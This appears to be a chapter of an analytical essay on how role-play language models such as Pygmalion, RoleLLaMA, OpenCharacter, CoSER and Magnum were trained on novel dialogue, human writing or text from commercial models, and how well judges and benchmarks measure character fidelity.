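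For Pygmalion 2, the developers threw out all the pure role-play data that OpenAI models had written, along with several instruction datasets of doubtful quality, because "if the data is soulless, the model is soulless". Posts from role-play forums made up almost a quarter of the new mixture. The developers added stories, text-adventure transcripts and a small number of role-play logs written with Claude, which users had told them was more expressive. They limited the PIPPA data to logs submitted before Pygmalion 6B came out, hoping to recover that model's charm.

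Even so, the largest single source in the mixture was OpenOrca, a collection of instruction data from which the developers took up to 400,000 answers by GPT-4. PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-2-13b*, the page where the group released the larger version, lists it beside PIPPA. Within weeks of publishing the warning, the developers were therefore training on a great deal of OpenAI's text. They now objected only to using GPT-4's text for the characters, not to using it to train a model to follow instructions. The post doesn't establish that this division worked. The developers relied on a team of testers, and found that versions with better benchmark scores sometimes turned out worse. They used a similar mixture afterwards, and the notes for Pygmalion-3, as reproduced by FriendliAI, again list PIPPA, role-play forums and instruction data.

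*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which researchers at the chat app Chai assigned thousands of new users to different models for 30 days. The models included Pygmalion 6B, Vicuna 13B, which was trained on ShareGPT, and GPT-3.5. Users spent about as much time with Vicuna as with Pygmalion, though Vicuna is twice the size. Fewer of Vicuna's users came back at first, but the number returning then fell more slowly than Pygmalion's. Users were more engaged with GPT-3.5 than with either.

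The result for GPT-3.5 suggests that a general commercial model can make an engaging companion, but it had about 29 times as many parameters as Pygmalion. The comparison between Pygmalion and Vicuna is fairer but still imperfect, because Chai had trained both further on conversations and used a second model to pick their best replies. Time spent in an app is also a poor measure of character fidelity, since a user may happily chat for hours with a bot that has stopped playing its character.

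## RoleBench and OpenCharacter: role-play data written by models on request

When PygmalionAI's developers rebuilt their training data in 2023, they kept GPT-4's general answers but removed the role-play that OpenAI's models had written. Meanwhile, other researchers were asking commercial models to write in character and training small open models on the results, which is targeted imitation applied to role-play.

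### Adding a role to the request

Developers usually assign a role in the system prompt, the text before the conversation that tells the model who it is and how to behave. Open instruction datasets commonly use one fixed system prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *RNR* that models trained on such data often overlook or misread the roles and rules that a developer sets.

Their remedy reuses the requests in Alpaca, an existing dataset, but not its answers. For each request, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote a suitable role with up to eight rules, then answered in that role. For comparison, the researchers also had Claude 2 answer the same requests with no role. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model, on each set, so the two resulting models differed only in whether the researchers had asked Claude for a role.

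The researchers then counted how often each student met every requirement in a new system prompt. The student trained without roles did so 47.1% of the time, and the student trained with them 64.7%. In a repeat of the experiment with 50,000 requests from UltraChat, another instruction dataset, adding roles raised the rate from 52.6% to 66.3%. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of over 25%, is relative. Claude 2 itself reached 79.5%. The worst Alpaca student, at 37.1%, had trained with one fixed prompt describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, so it had probably learned to ignore the system prompt.

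Claude 2.1 graded the answers, and it is closely related to Claude 2, which wrote training data for both models. Any bias towards Claude 2 should therefore have helped both. Three people who graded a smaller set of answers also passed the model trained on roles more often. The gain was smaller with a larger base model, at about 7 points for Llama 2 13B.

This is good evidence that the request matters even when the teacher stays the same. However, most of the roles are jobs for an assistant. The researchers told Claude not to give the roles names, and one example in its instructions is an AI career coach who must be polite and must end the conversation if the user is rude. Under that rule, Maren would have to end the scene at the bridge as soon as the fugitive was rude.

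### How RoleLLM made its data

In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) had already asked OpenAI's models for actual characters. They collected 940 scripts, mostly from films and television, and had GPT-4 suggest characters with distinctive ways of speaking. They checked its suggestions and chose 100, including Sherlock Holmes, Shrek and Hannibal Lecter. GPT-4 wrote a description and catchphrases for most of them, which the researchers verified, and the sample dialogue came from the scripts.

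The next step, Context-Instruct, was meant to teach the student what each character knows. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a character's description or a stretch of script and asked it to write questions for the character, answer them and rate how sound each question was. They kept the questions with the highest ratings and removed near-duplicates. The prompt includes examples of poor questions, such as asking Tony Stark about his life on Krypton, Superman's home planet. In the sample answer, Stark apologises for the confusion and explains that Krypton belongs to DC Comics, which is how an assistant would answer, with "I" and "my" added.

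For speaking style, they used RoleGPT, which is GPT-4 with a prompt containing the character's description and catchphrases, followed by five relevant exchanges from the script, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation. They also told GPT-4 not to be "too formal or polite" and never to reveal that it is a language model. They then gave RoleGPT general requests from Alpaca and similar datasets. Asked to count the items in a list of three fruits, RoleGPT answers as Lecter, "Three, my dear", and calls them a "charming little selection".

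The two methods produced RoleBench, a dataset of 168,093 samples, of which RoleGPT wrote 147,609. Before using it, the researchers deleted unfinished answers, answers that revealed an AI and answers that declined the request. This should have kept most of GPT-4's refusals away from the student. But the rule, as they describe it, makes no exception for a character who declines for reasons of his own. Lecter therefore always counts the fruit. (The dataset's villains later became training data for safety research, and *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned models on ten of its roles.)

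The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the English part of RoleBench and named the result RoleLLaMA. Each training example begins with the character's name, description and catchphrases, and only the answer counts towards the loss.

### How RoleLLaMA compared with its teacher

The researchers scored each model by how much its wording overlapped with reference answers. They also had GPT-4 and three graduate students compare its answers with RoleGPT's.

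| Model | Overlap with reference answers | Preferred to RoleGPT by GPT-4 | Preferred to RoleGPT by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B, untrained | 16.9 | – | – |
| LLaMA trained on film and television scripts | 8.1 | – | – |
| Alpaca 7B | 28.8 | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 25.2 | 32.0% | 23.4% |
| Character.AI | 39.3 | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| RoleLLaMA 7B | 36.2 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| RoleGPT | 47.7 | – | – |

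General instruction data helped, since Alpaca and Vicuna both scored well above untrained LLaMA, but role-play data helped much more. The graduate students preferred RoleLLaMA to its teacher 52% of the time, which is too close to even to count as a win on about 500 questions. For ten characters kept out of training, the figure was 56.1%.

The overlap scores for speaking style compare a model's answers with reference answers written by RoleGPT, so a model gets credit for sounding like GPT-4's version of Jack Sparrow, whether or not that version is good. This may also partly explain why the student trained on scripts did so badly. Wang, Peng and colleagues blame noise in the scripts, but film dialogue also gives a model no practice at answering general questions, such as those about fruit. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of human-written role-play. CoSER, a later paper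 that introduces a dataset drawn from novels, describes human-written role-play as better than model-written text.

RoleLLaMA outscored RoleGPT by 38.1 to 32.3 on knowledge of the characters. The researchers took the test questions from those they had filtered out of the training data, many because they resembled questions that stayed in, so RoleLLaMA could do well by remembering its training. On characters it had never seen, it scored 25.7, almost the same as untrained LLaMA. It had learned facts about particular characters and a way of speaking that carried over to new ones.

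Some of RoleLLaMA's answers also imitate the character much better than they answer the question. One question asks whether weights of 10, 9, 8 and 7 kg are in order from heaviest to lightest. RoleLLaMA, playing Sparrow, begins "Why yes, mate", mentions a "7-kerel weight" and concludes that none is "heavier nor lighter than each other". The researchers count this as correct. In the models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT output, a confident style also improved faster than accuracy.

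### OpenCharacter and its 20,000 invented people

Training on a hundred famous characters doesn't prepare a model well for users who make up their own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *OpenCharacter* by using many more characters. They started from Persona Hub, a public collection of one-sentence descriptions of people, such as a writer who documents a pioneer's influence. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, expanded about 20,000 of these into profiles. The writer became Eleanor Whitfield, a 42-year-old from Portland, Oregon, with rectangular glasses and a deep respect for history.

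The researchers then took about 102,000 requests from Alpaca, Persona Hub and LIMA, a small hand-picked dataset. They assigned each request to three characters at random and compared two ways of getting an answer. In rewriting, a model put the dataset's existing answer into the character's voice. In generating, the model wrote a new answer from only the character's profile and the request.

OpenCharacter tried both GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct as the writer, and used the Meta model for the final dataset. Its dialogue therefore comes from a model with open weights, though one that Meta had trained as an assistant.

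Students trained on generated answers scored clearly higher than those trained on rewritten ones. With the same requests and the Meta model as writer, a student that started from the LLaMA-3 8B base model scored 4.64 out of 5 with generated answers and 4.21 with rewritten ones. A student that started from LLaMA-3 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant version, scored 4.66 and 4.37. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not expect this result, and suggest that the old answers in Alpaca and LIMA were poor material for rewriting.

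For the students that started from the base model, generating raised the score for linguistic habits from 3.81 to 4.17 and the score for justifying the character's actions from 3.98 to 4.89. The larger gain in justification suggests another explanation, which is that a rewritten answer uses the character's vocabulary but keeps the original writer's decisions about what to say. If Maren's reply began as an assistant's list of options for the fugitive, rewriting it in her voice would not give her a reason to keep the bar down.

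Generated answers also sound partly like the assistant. The researchers print two answers to a question about whether brain cells can move, both in the voice of a character. The rewritten one opens with "Ah, what a fascinating inquiry!" and the generated one with "What a fascinating question!" The generated answer adds dusty books and scribbled notes, but then explains what is "essential to note".

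### What "comparable to GPT-4o" rests on

The claim that OpenCharacter's best model performs comparably to GPT-4o rests on PersonaGym, a test with 200 personas and 10,000 questions. GPT-4o was the only judge. It gave five scores, each from 1 to 5, and the overall result is their average.

| Model | Overall | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | Toxicity control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
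| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct, before role-play training | 4.45 | 4.54 | 4.05 | 4.58 |
| The same model after OpenCharacter training | 4.52 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.53 | 4.72 | 3.80 | 4.97 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, the teacher | 4.58 | 4.72 | 4.33 | 4.59 |

The student scores within 0.01 of GPT-4o, but it was only 0.08 behind before training on the new data. An ordinary 8B assistant nearly matches GPT-4o here, so either ordinary assistants are already good at this kind of role-play or the test doesn't separate good role-play from mediocre. Nearly all of the student's gain comes from linguistic habits and toxicity control, and a higher toxicity control score is a doubtful improvement in a model that may have to play a torturer. Persona consistency, the score closest to character fidelity, fell slightly.

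### Judges that are related to the teacher

A model judge may also favour a student that writes the way the judge does. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this directly. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers trained a separate student on each set of answers and had the three teachers judge the students against one another. For two teachers i and j, the bias score is

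$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

where W with the subscripts i and j is the win rate that judge j gives to i's student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The bias score averages this excess with the matching one for Gemini's student.

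For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with the other. For LLaMA and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and LLaMA it was close to zero. The bias was worst for the smallest students and particularly affected subjective questions. This is a problem for role-play, where many students are small and most questions are subjective.

These results cast more doubt on *RoleLLM* than on *OpenCharacter*. In *RoleLLM*, GPT-4 both wrote the style data and judged the student models, the closest possible relation between teacher and judge. It rated RoleLLaMA higher than the graduate students did, by about 4 points for familiar characters and 8 for new ones. But the graduate students also ranked RoleLLaMA far above Alpaca and Vicuna, so the main result holds. *OpenCharacter* reports no human ratings, but its dialogue came from a LLaMA model and its judge was GPT-4o,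 the pairing with almost no measured bias. GPT-4o scored students of the LLaMA teacher above its own students in three of four comparisons.

However, a score near zero shows only that two judges agree about each other's students. They might agree because both favor the polite, orderly prose they produce themselves. Only human raters or a very different judge could reveal this shared preference.

Model judges may also not follow a scene well enough to score it. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a two-turn exchange from a novel, a script or an educational video and asked which of four or five candidates had spoken the second line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The gap overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed the exchanges that another model found easy and chosen mostly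 similar characters as wrong answers. The models also date from 2025. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) found that people mostly preferred the same models as its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer judges look fairly trustworthy on these tasks, but that doesn't show that the scores GPT-4o gave more than a year earlier were reliable.

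### Questions are not scenes

Even with better judges, the evaluation would still cover only answers to single questions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared role-play datasets in *RoleMRC* and found that RoleLLM's has one turn per conversation and about 30 words per reply, whereas several others average between 5 and 16 turns. PIPPA's conversations average 40 messages. Wang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their method for single questions and that this limits its use in longer dialogue.

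Apart from the difference in length, a character in a scene also has to respond to the user's actions with wants of its own, whereas in RoleBench and OpenCharacter it answers the user's requests. Reviewers who checked a sample of RoleBench found that every reply addressed the request, while 84% reflected the character's style and personality. A student model trained on this data learns varied voices, but its characters all behave the same way, by helping whoever is asking. The range of characters is therefore still narrow, though less obviously so. In OpenCharacter's training data, the system prompt even includes an explicit instruction for every character to be "helpful and harmless".

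Commercial models can also write scenes. Lu, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for free conversations between a character and a user, some with narrated actions. The dialogues averaged more than nine turns. The question-and-answer format was a choice made by the researchers who used it, and a developer could choose differently.

OpenCharacter's best reply is that a model can play characters that users invent only if it has trained on a great many contrasting ones, and people can't write that many by hand. It compares its own 20,000 characters with the 250 in the public part of a Chinese dataset written by people. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no test that varies only the number of characters.

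Their results are also evidence against Gosling and Dale's warning. With all six versions of the training data, the student that started from Meta's assistant outscored the one that started from the base model, by 0.02 to 0.16. So on this test, earlier training as an assistant slightly helped a model that then trained on role-play. PersonaGym scores answers to set questions, so it can't measure whether that earlier training would also help in a forty-turn role-play with an unhelpful toll-keeper.

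## CoSER and Operation Veja: dialogue from novels and from human writers

Novels are an obvious place to look for role-play data free of an assistant's habits. People wrote the dialogue, and the characters want things from one another, lie, stall and walk out, whereas the characters in RoleBench and OpenCharacter mostly answer requests.

For *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the text of 771 books, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Dracula* and *The Hunger Games*, from the top 1,000 on a readers' list of the best books ever. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to convert the books into a dataset, also called CoSER, of 29,798 conversations with 392,298 messages, covering 17,966 characters. The conversations average about 13 messages and can involve more than two characters.

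### How Claude turned novels into scenes

A program cut each book into chunks, mostly at chapter headings. Claude read each chunk, picked out the important events, summarised them and extracted the conversations. When a scene ran past the end of a chunk, Claude marked it as unfinished and continued it in the next. In a further request, Claude described the setting and each character's motivation more fully, without giving away what happens next. Claude then matched different names for the same character, such as Lord Snow and Jon Snow, and wrote the character profiles.

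A message can contain speech, actions in round brackets and thoughts in square brackets. Other characters can't see the thoughts. A character can reply with only an action and a thought, which lets a model stay silent in character. A separate role called Environment supplies weather, crowds and other changes in the scene.

In a scene from *A Storm of Swords*, Sansa Stark's jealous aunt accuses her of throwing herself at a man, and Sansa answers, "That's not true." The CoSER dataset adds a thought before her answer: "I'm trembling with fear, but I must defend myself." Claude probably wrote the thought, since Wang and colleagues say that speech always comes from the book, while Claude could infer actions and thoughts from the context. They admit that novels often say little about what characters think, and that the inferred thoughts hardly capture sophisticated thinking.

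Their prompt gave Claude more freedom than this suggests. They asked for at least ten messages per conversation, each starting with a thought, and told Claude to "create dialogue that aligns closely with the plot details" where a scene had no explicit conversation. The researchers don't report how often Claude did this. Novelists probably wrote most of the speech, since the prompt gives priority to the book's own dialogue, but nobody has published the share.

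As a safety measure, the researchers cut 110 conversations short, removing 602 messages, or less than 0.2% of all messages. Most of the cruelty in these novels should therefore remain in the dataset. Other researchers have since used it to build a test of villain role-play.

### Training a model to speak one character's lines

Each training example is one conversation from one character's side, so the scene between Sansa and her aunt yields two examples. The system prompt gives the character's profile and the situation, and sometimes their motivation, the other characters' profiles or a summary of the plot. Only the chosen character's messages count towards the loss, and everyone else's lines serve as context. Wang and colleagues call this given-circumstance acting, after the director Konstantin Stanislavski, who trained actors to perform within a specified situation. They varied the wording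 of the prompts and left the thoughts out of half the examples.

The two student models, CoSER 8B and CoSER 70B, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models, which were already trained as assistants. To preserve their general abilities, the researchers mixed the 100 million tokens of role-play data with about the same amount of instruction data from Tülu 3.

Most of that instruction data is model-written too. By a rough count of its published components, about three quarters of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 examples have model-written answers, mostly from OpenAI's models. More than a tenth of the examples come from safety datasets, which include refusals. The researchers don't specify which examples they used, but half of their student models' training text was general instruction data, and commercial models probably wrote most of it. CoSER is therefore a poor test of training without commercial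 models. It comes closer to testing what happens when novelists decide what the characters say and do and commercial models supply much of the rest.

### CoSER 70B against GPT-4o

The researchers tested models on 200 scenes, half of them from books that the students hadn't trained on. The other half came from the final tenth of books whose earlier parts were in the training data. The model under test plays every character in turn, for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original scene and lists the flaws, giving each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

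$$s = 100 - 5\sum_f v_f + 1.5\,n$$

where v with the subscript f is the severity of flaw f, and n is the number of turns. The last term makes up for the fact that longer scenes collect more flaws.

In one scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing the characters, GPT-4o identified three flaws in character fidelity, with severities of 4, 3 and 3. If the scene ran for the full 20 turns, the score is 100 − 50 + 30 = 80, which matches the published figure. Its critique was that the sarcastic Mr Bennet had become tender and that Elizabeth talked openly to him about her feelings for Mr Darcy. Claude had made both characters warmer and franker, which fits the worry that the assistant persona carries over into role-play.

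Unusually, the scoring rules penalise characters who behave like a helpful AI assistant, for instance by moralising or giving in too easily, unless that is the character's personality. GPT-4o deducts these points under anthropomorphism, which measures how human the characters seem.

| Model | Overall score | Anthropomorphism | Character fidelity | Human rating, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
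| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.0 | 45.4 | 40.2 | 3.6 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.5 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 | – |
| CoSER 70B | 59.1 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 48.9 | 49.0 | 5.0 |

Training on CoSER raised the overall score by about 3.5 points at both model sizes. CoSER 70B scored just below GPT-4o when GPT-4o was the judge. But human raters preferred CoSER 70B in 86.9% of its comparisons with other models, compared with 47.2% for GPT-4o.

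In the human evaluation, three people scored 20 scenes each, and each scene had only one rater. They didn't rate Llama 3.1 70B, so we can't tell from their scores how much of CoSER 70B's lead came from the novels. For the 8B model, the novels raised the score by about one point out of ten.

Human raters and GPT-4o agreed on which of two models was better only 68.6% of the time. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the original scene, matched the raters' choice 75.3% of the time. CoSER 70B had the highest BLEU score of any model, 58% above the best model outside the CoSER pair. But the raters could also see the original scene, so they may have been rewarding closeness to the book as well as good acting.

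A scene from *A Dance with Dragons*, in which Queen Cersei must walk naked through a jeering crowd, shows the difference in style most clearly. In the original conversation, she says only "Yes, septa" aloud. CoSER 70B's Cersei says nothing, GPT-4o's announces that she is a lioness and will rise again, and Claude's threatens revenge in every turn. Wang and colleagues chose this example, so it probably favors their model, but it does show a model learning what a character leaves unsaid. The thoughts CoSER 70B gives her are less impressive. The original Cersei thinks bitterly that they could have given her sandals, while CoSER 70B's keeps telling herself that she must endure and will not falter.

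The CoSER models also gave short answers in personality interviews and sometimes declined to answer. The researchers had to add a request for honest, detailed replies before they could score the interviews.

Some of this advantage may be easy to get by giving a model a few lines of the novel's dialogue. When the researchers started each scene with its first three original messages, GPT-4o scored 67.6 and CoSER 70B scored 65.5. Qwen-2-72B, an ordinary assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 65.8, though it had trailed CoSER 70B by two points without those messages. The smaller CoSER model kept its advantage over Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 65.2 to 59.4.

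The gains also held on books outside the training data, where CoSER 70B scored 60.8 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 56.9. But these books are famous, and Llama's pretraining data probably included many of them, or discussions of them. On LifeChoice, a test of predicting characters' decisions in novels, CoSER 70B scored 93.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.0%, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 86.5% without the new training. A model playing Maren couldn't rely on what it learned about her in pretraining, because nobody has written a novel about her.

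### Whether the human dialogue made the difference

The researchers also trained versions of both students without the characters' thoughts. This roughly separates the novelists' contribution from Claude's, since Claude inferred many of the thoughts while the speech came mainly from the books. The researchers tested the models both with and without thoughts.

| Model | Tested with thoughts | Tested without thoughts |
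| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| 70B, trained without thoughts | 56.0 | 55.3 |
| CoSER 70B | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| 8B, trained without thoughts | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.5 | 54.7 |

On the standard test, which includes thoughts, training the 70B model on dialogue and actions alone raised its score by only half a point. Adding thoughts to the training data raised it by another three. That comparison is a little unfair, because the model trained without thoughts had never practised writing them. On the test without thoughts, dialogue and actions alone raised the score by about two points, roughly half of the full gain. For the 8B model, they accounted for nearly all of it. The novelists' dialogue seems to help, but at the larger size the thoughts, many of them written by Claude, appear to matter at least as much.

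The only experiment that compares human and model dialogue directly is in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper. They had GPT-4o act out the situations from 200 scenes in novels. DeepSeek-R1 judged 100 of the scenes without seeing the originals as a reference, and scored the book versions at 85.1% and GPT-4o's at 76.2%. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each set. The version trained on the novels' dialogue scored 55.3%, and the version trained on GPT-4o's scored 54.7%.

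Operation Veja concludes that authentic dialogue consistently outperforms model-written dialogue. The result for the texts supports this, although DeepSeek-R1 may have recognised famous scenes. The result for the students barely supports it. Some models' average scores in the main test varied by more than a point between runs, so a difference of 0.6 could easily be chance. The dataset of two hundred scenes is also less than 1% the size of CoSER, and a larger one might produce a clearer difference. The only controlled comparison so far shows almost no benefit from using lines written by a novelist rather than by GPT-4o.

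The paper's other evidence is the weak result of Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a role-play model trained on model-written dialogue. It scored 54.7, slightly below Llama 3.1 70B's 55.5. But different companies trained the two models using different methods, and Higgs scored higher, 64.4 to 62.8, when scenes began with three original messages.

### Adding more of the commercial teacher

CoSER's first author later helped write *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls the characters' thoughts in CoSER "often short and shallow". *HER* used a commercial model to write longer thoughts and a hidden plan for each turn. In the same pass, the model revised the characters' actions and speech to fit the new thoughts, which meant it could change the novelists' words that had been CoSER's main selling point.

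This doesn't seem to have hurt performance. On CoSER's test, with a Qwen model as judge, the base model Qwen3-32B scored 50.9 after supervised fine-tuning on the new data, compared with 36.0 for CoSER 70B. The two fine-tuned models had different starting models, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the extra thoughts alone.

In the same results, CoSER 70B, which was trained on great novels, beat GPT-4o, a commercial assistant from 2024, but scored far below the commercial assistants available by January 2026. Du and colleagues scored GPT-4o at 27.7, Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.4, Gemini 3 Pro at 61.8 and GPT-5.1 at 61.1. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the judge is different and stricter.

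Researchers still use the smaller CoSER model as a point of comparison. *ACTOR* (2026), a November paper on role-play from literature, includes a scene in which two characters discuss a model of a dome. An ordinary Qwen assistant has both characters repeat nearly the same description of a handshake. CoSER 8B avoids this repetition and has a character ask about the dome's shape, but the conversation soon drifts into general reassurance. The reassurance sounds like an assistant, and CoSER 8B began as one, but a single selected scene can't show where the habit came from.

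### Why a teacher's skill might cap its data

Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operation Veja* that novels and commercial models are both the wrong source of training data. They reached this view while trying to build a model that could play Makise Kurisu, a neuroscientist from the science-fiction story *Steins;Gate*. She is intensely curious but guarded with other people, and no method they tried reproduced both traits at once.

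Operation Veja starts from the idea that a believable person constantly weighs conflicting values, such as politeness and efficiency. To write such a character, the teacher model has to weigh both values too. According to the paper, current models can't do this and let one value override the other, which produces characters who are either too mean or too ready to share everything. A student model trained on that dialogue learns the same imbalance, and passes it on if the developer later uses it as a teacher. The paper calls this a "recursive quality ceiling".

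Maren, the toll-keeper, has a conflict of this kind. She needs the money, but soldiers burned her village. A teacher model that writes only her greed will have her sell the fugitive to the soldiers, and one that writes only her sympathy will have her lift the bar for free. Neither is as interesting as a Maren who demands the boots and keeps glancing down the road. A student model can't learn to write this third Maren if she never appears in the teacher's scenes, however many there are.

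The loss function gives this argument some support because it rewards a student for copying everything in its teacher's output, including the faults. The results for RoleLLaMA and OpenCharacter are also consistent with the argument, since neither student clearly beat its teacher overall.

But the formula makes the student match the dataset, which can be better than the teacher's average work. If a teacher balances Maren's values in one scene out of ten and someone can recognise that scene, the developer can keep it and delete the other nine. Reinforcement learning can use selection in a similar way. When Du and colleagues let their student write its own replies and rewarded those that another model judged better, its score rose from 50.9 to 53.1. The cap is strict only if the teacher never balances the values correctly or nobody can recognise when it does.

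The teacher model may also do only part of the writing. Human raters scored CoSER 70B at 6.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.2, although Claude had prepared all of CoSER's role-play data. The scenes came from novels, so Claude didn't have to invent good ones.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that no current model can balance conflicting values. Liu and colleagues support it with their own experience and an example about GPT-4, a model from 2023, but they don't test it. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Opus on CoSER's test suggests that commercial models have since become much better at playing characters, so if a teacher model's skill does limit the quality of the data it produces, that limit has been rising.

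### The case against novels

Liu and colleagues object to training on literature for two reasons. First, a novelist's dialogue implies a lot of thinking that isn't written down, such as whether a character feels comfortable enough to joke, so a model isn't directly trained on it. Second, novels tend to convey a character's past through narration, and characters rarely explain their actions by recalling their childhood aloud. A model trained on the dialogue alone may therefore never learn to use a backstory, and so ignore the one in its prompt.

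CoSER already partly addresses both objections by adding thoughts to the messages and a profile to the prompt, but Claude wrote the profiles and many of the thoughts. If a teacher model can't reason well about conflicting values, it can't supply the reasoning missing from a novel either. On this view, a novelist's dialogue makes flawed training data whether it comes with no reasoning or with a model's reasoning.

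The evidence on whether CoSER's students use a character's past is mixed. Wang and colleagues gave the models extra material about a character during the test. Summaries of three past experiences barely raised CoSER 70B's score, from 59.1 to 59.2, while one earlier conversation raised it to 62.6. The model gained much more from dialogue than from biography, as the objection predicts. The pattern reversed with CoSER 8B, where the summaries added about a point and the earlier conversation added nothing.

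### Fifteen writers and one neuroscientist

Liu and colleagues propose that people write the dialogue from a profile of the character's values, experiences, judgments and abilities (VEJA). Experiences shape values, both produce judgments, and abilities determine what the character can talk about with authority. For example, a character who once went to court over a contract might distrust handshake deals. When a stranger offers one, the writer knows why the character is suspicious and can have the character mention the court case.

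Operation Veja tested the idea on Kurisu alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote conversations between her and 20 invented users, set at various points in a ten-day story. Fifteen people received the same timeline and a VEJA profile, and each wrote an imagined conversation with her. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared one conversation from each set, presented in random order with their authorship hidden, and chose the one more faithful to Kurisu. In 100 comparisons, it chose the human text 43 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28 times, with 29 ties.

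Without the ties, the human text won 43 of 71 comparisons, or 61%. Liu and colleagues call this a significant win rate, but they report no statistical test. A sign test asks how often a judge with no preference, in effect tossing a coin 71 times, would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=43}^{71}\binom{71}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{71} \approx 0.10$$

That is about one time in ten, and the usual threshold for significance is one in twenty. The human text would have needed 45 wins to meet that threshold. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the comparisons as independent. The researchers drew all 100 pairs from a small pool of conversations, so one unusually good or bad conversation could have affected several results.

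The paper also doesn't explain where the 29 ties came from, although the judge's printed instructions offer only A or B as answers.

Liu and colleagues admit that the pilot can't separate the effect of their method from the effect of using people. They reply that they recommend using skilled writers with the right framework. However, they describe giving the VEJA profile only to the people, so Gemini may have lost because it had less information about Kurisu. A fairer test would have given Gemini the same profile. Ideally, it would also have included people writing without the profile.

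The judge's published explanations have little to do with conflicting values. It rejected one of Gemini's conversations because Kurisu isn't known to speak Chinese, and another because it was sexually aggressive. It rejected a human-written one for straying into the user's friends and job, on the grounds that these were unlikely to interest her. A role-player might well have enjoyed that conversation more.

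Liu and colleagues' pilot compares the writing in the two sets, but they didn't train a model on either, so it doesn't show what a student model would learn from them. In CoSER's appendix, a nine-point advantage in dialogue quality shrank to 0.6 points once a student model had trained on the dialogue.

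## Magnum and KuaiRP: training characters on Claude's writing

PygmalionAI's users had already said in 2023 that Claude wrote more expressively than OpenAI's models. In June 2024, Alpin Dale, who co-wrote the PIPPA paper and its warning, posted the first of the Magnum models, a series from a group of developers called Anthracite. In *magnum-v1-72b*, the notes published with that model, the developers say they aimed to replicate the "prose quality" of Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus.

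So Magnum's developers chose their teacher for its style, one of the three possible limits on a student. This doesn't contradict Dale's warning a year earlier, which was about instruction data from OpenAI's models. Anthracite wanted a different company's model, mainly for its storytelling.

### What went into Magnum

The first Magnum was trained for one and a half passes over 55 million tokens of role-play, about half as much data as CoSER used. Later versions used several starting models and a growing number of datasets.

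| Magnum version | Starting model | Training data that Anthracite lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, 72B | Qwen-2 72B Instruct | 55 million tokens of role-play |
| Second, 32B | Qwen1.5 32B | A cleaned role-play dataset called Stheno, and three general instruction datasets |
| Sixth, 123B | Mistral Large Instruct | Filtered Stheno data, instruction data from Claude Opus, and Claude's creative writing |
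| Ninth, 34B | Yi-1.5 34B | The same three kinds, plus two more sets of generated instructions and role-play |
| Version 4, 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Nine datasets, most of them with Claude or Opus in the name |

The developers seem to have found early on that role-play data wasn't enough. According to Anthracite's *magnum-v1-32b*, they added three instruction datasets, two of which they made specifically for Magnum to improve its prompt-following and coherence. PygmalionAI and CoSER's researchers also mixed general instruction data into their role-play data, so in all three cases role-play was only part of the training text.

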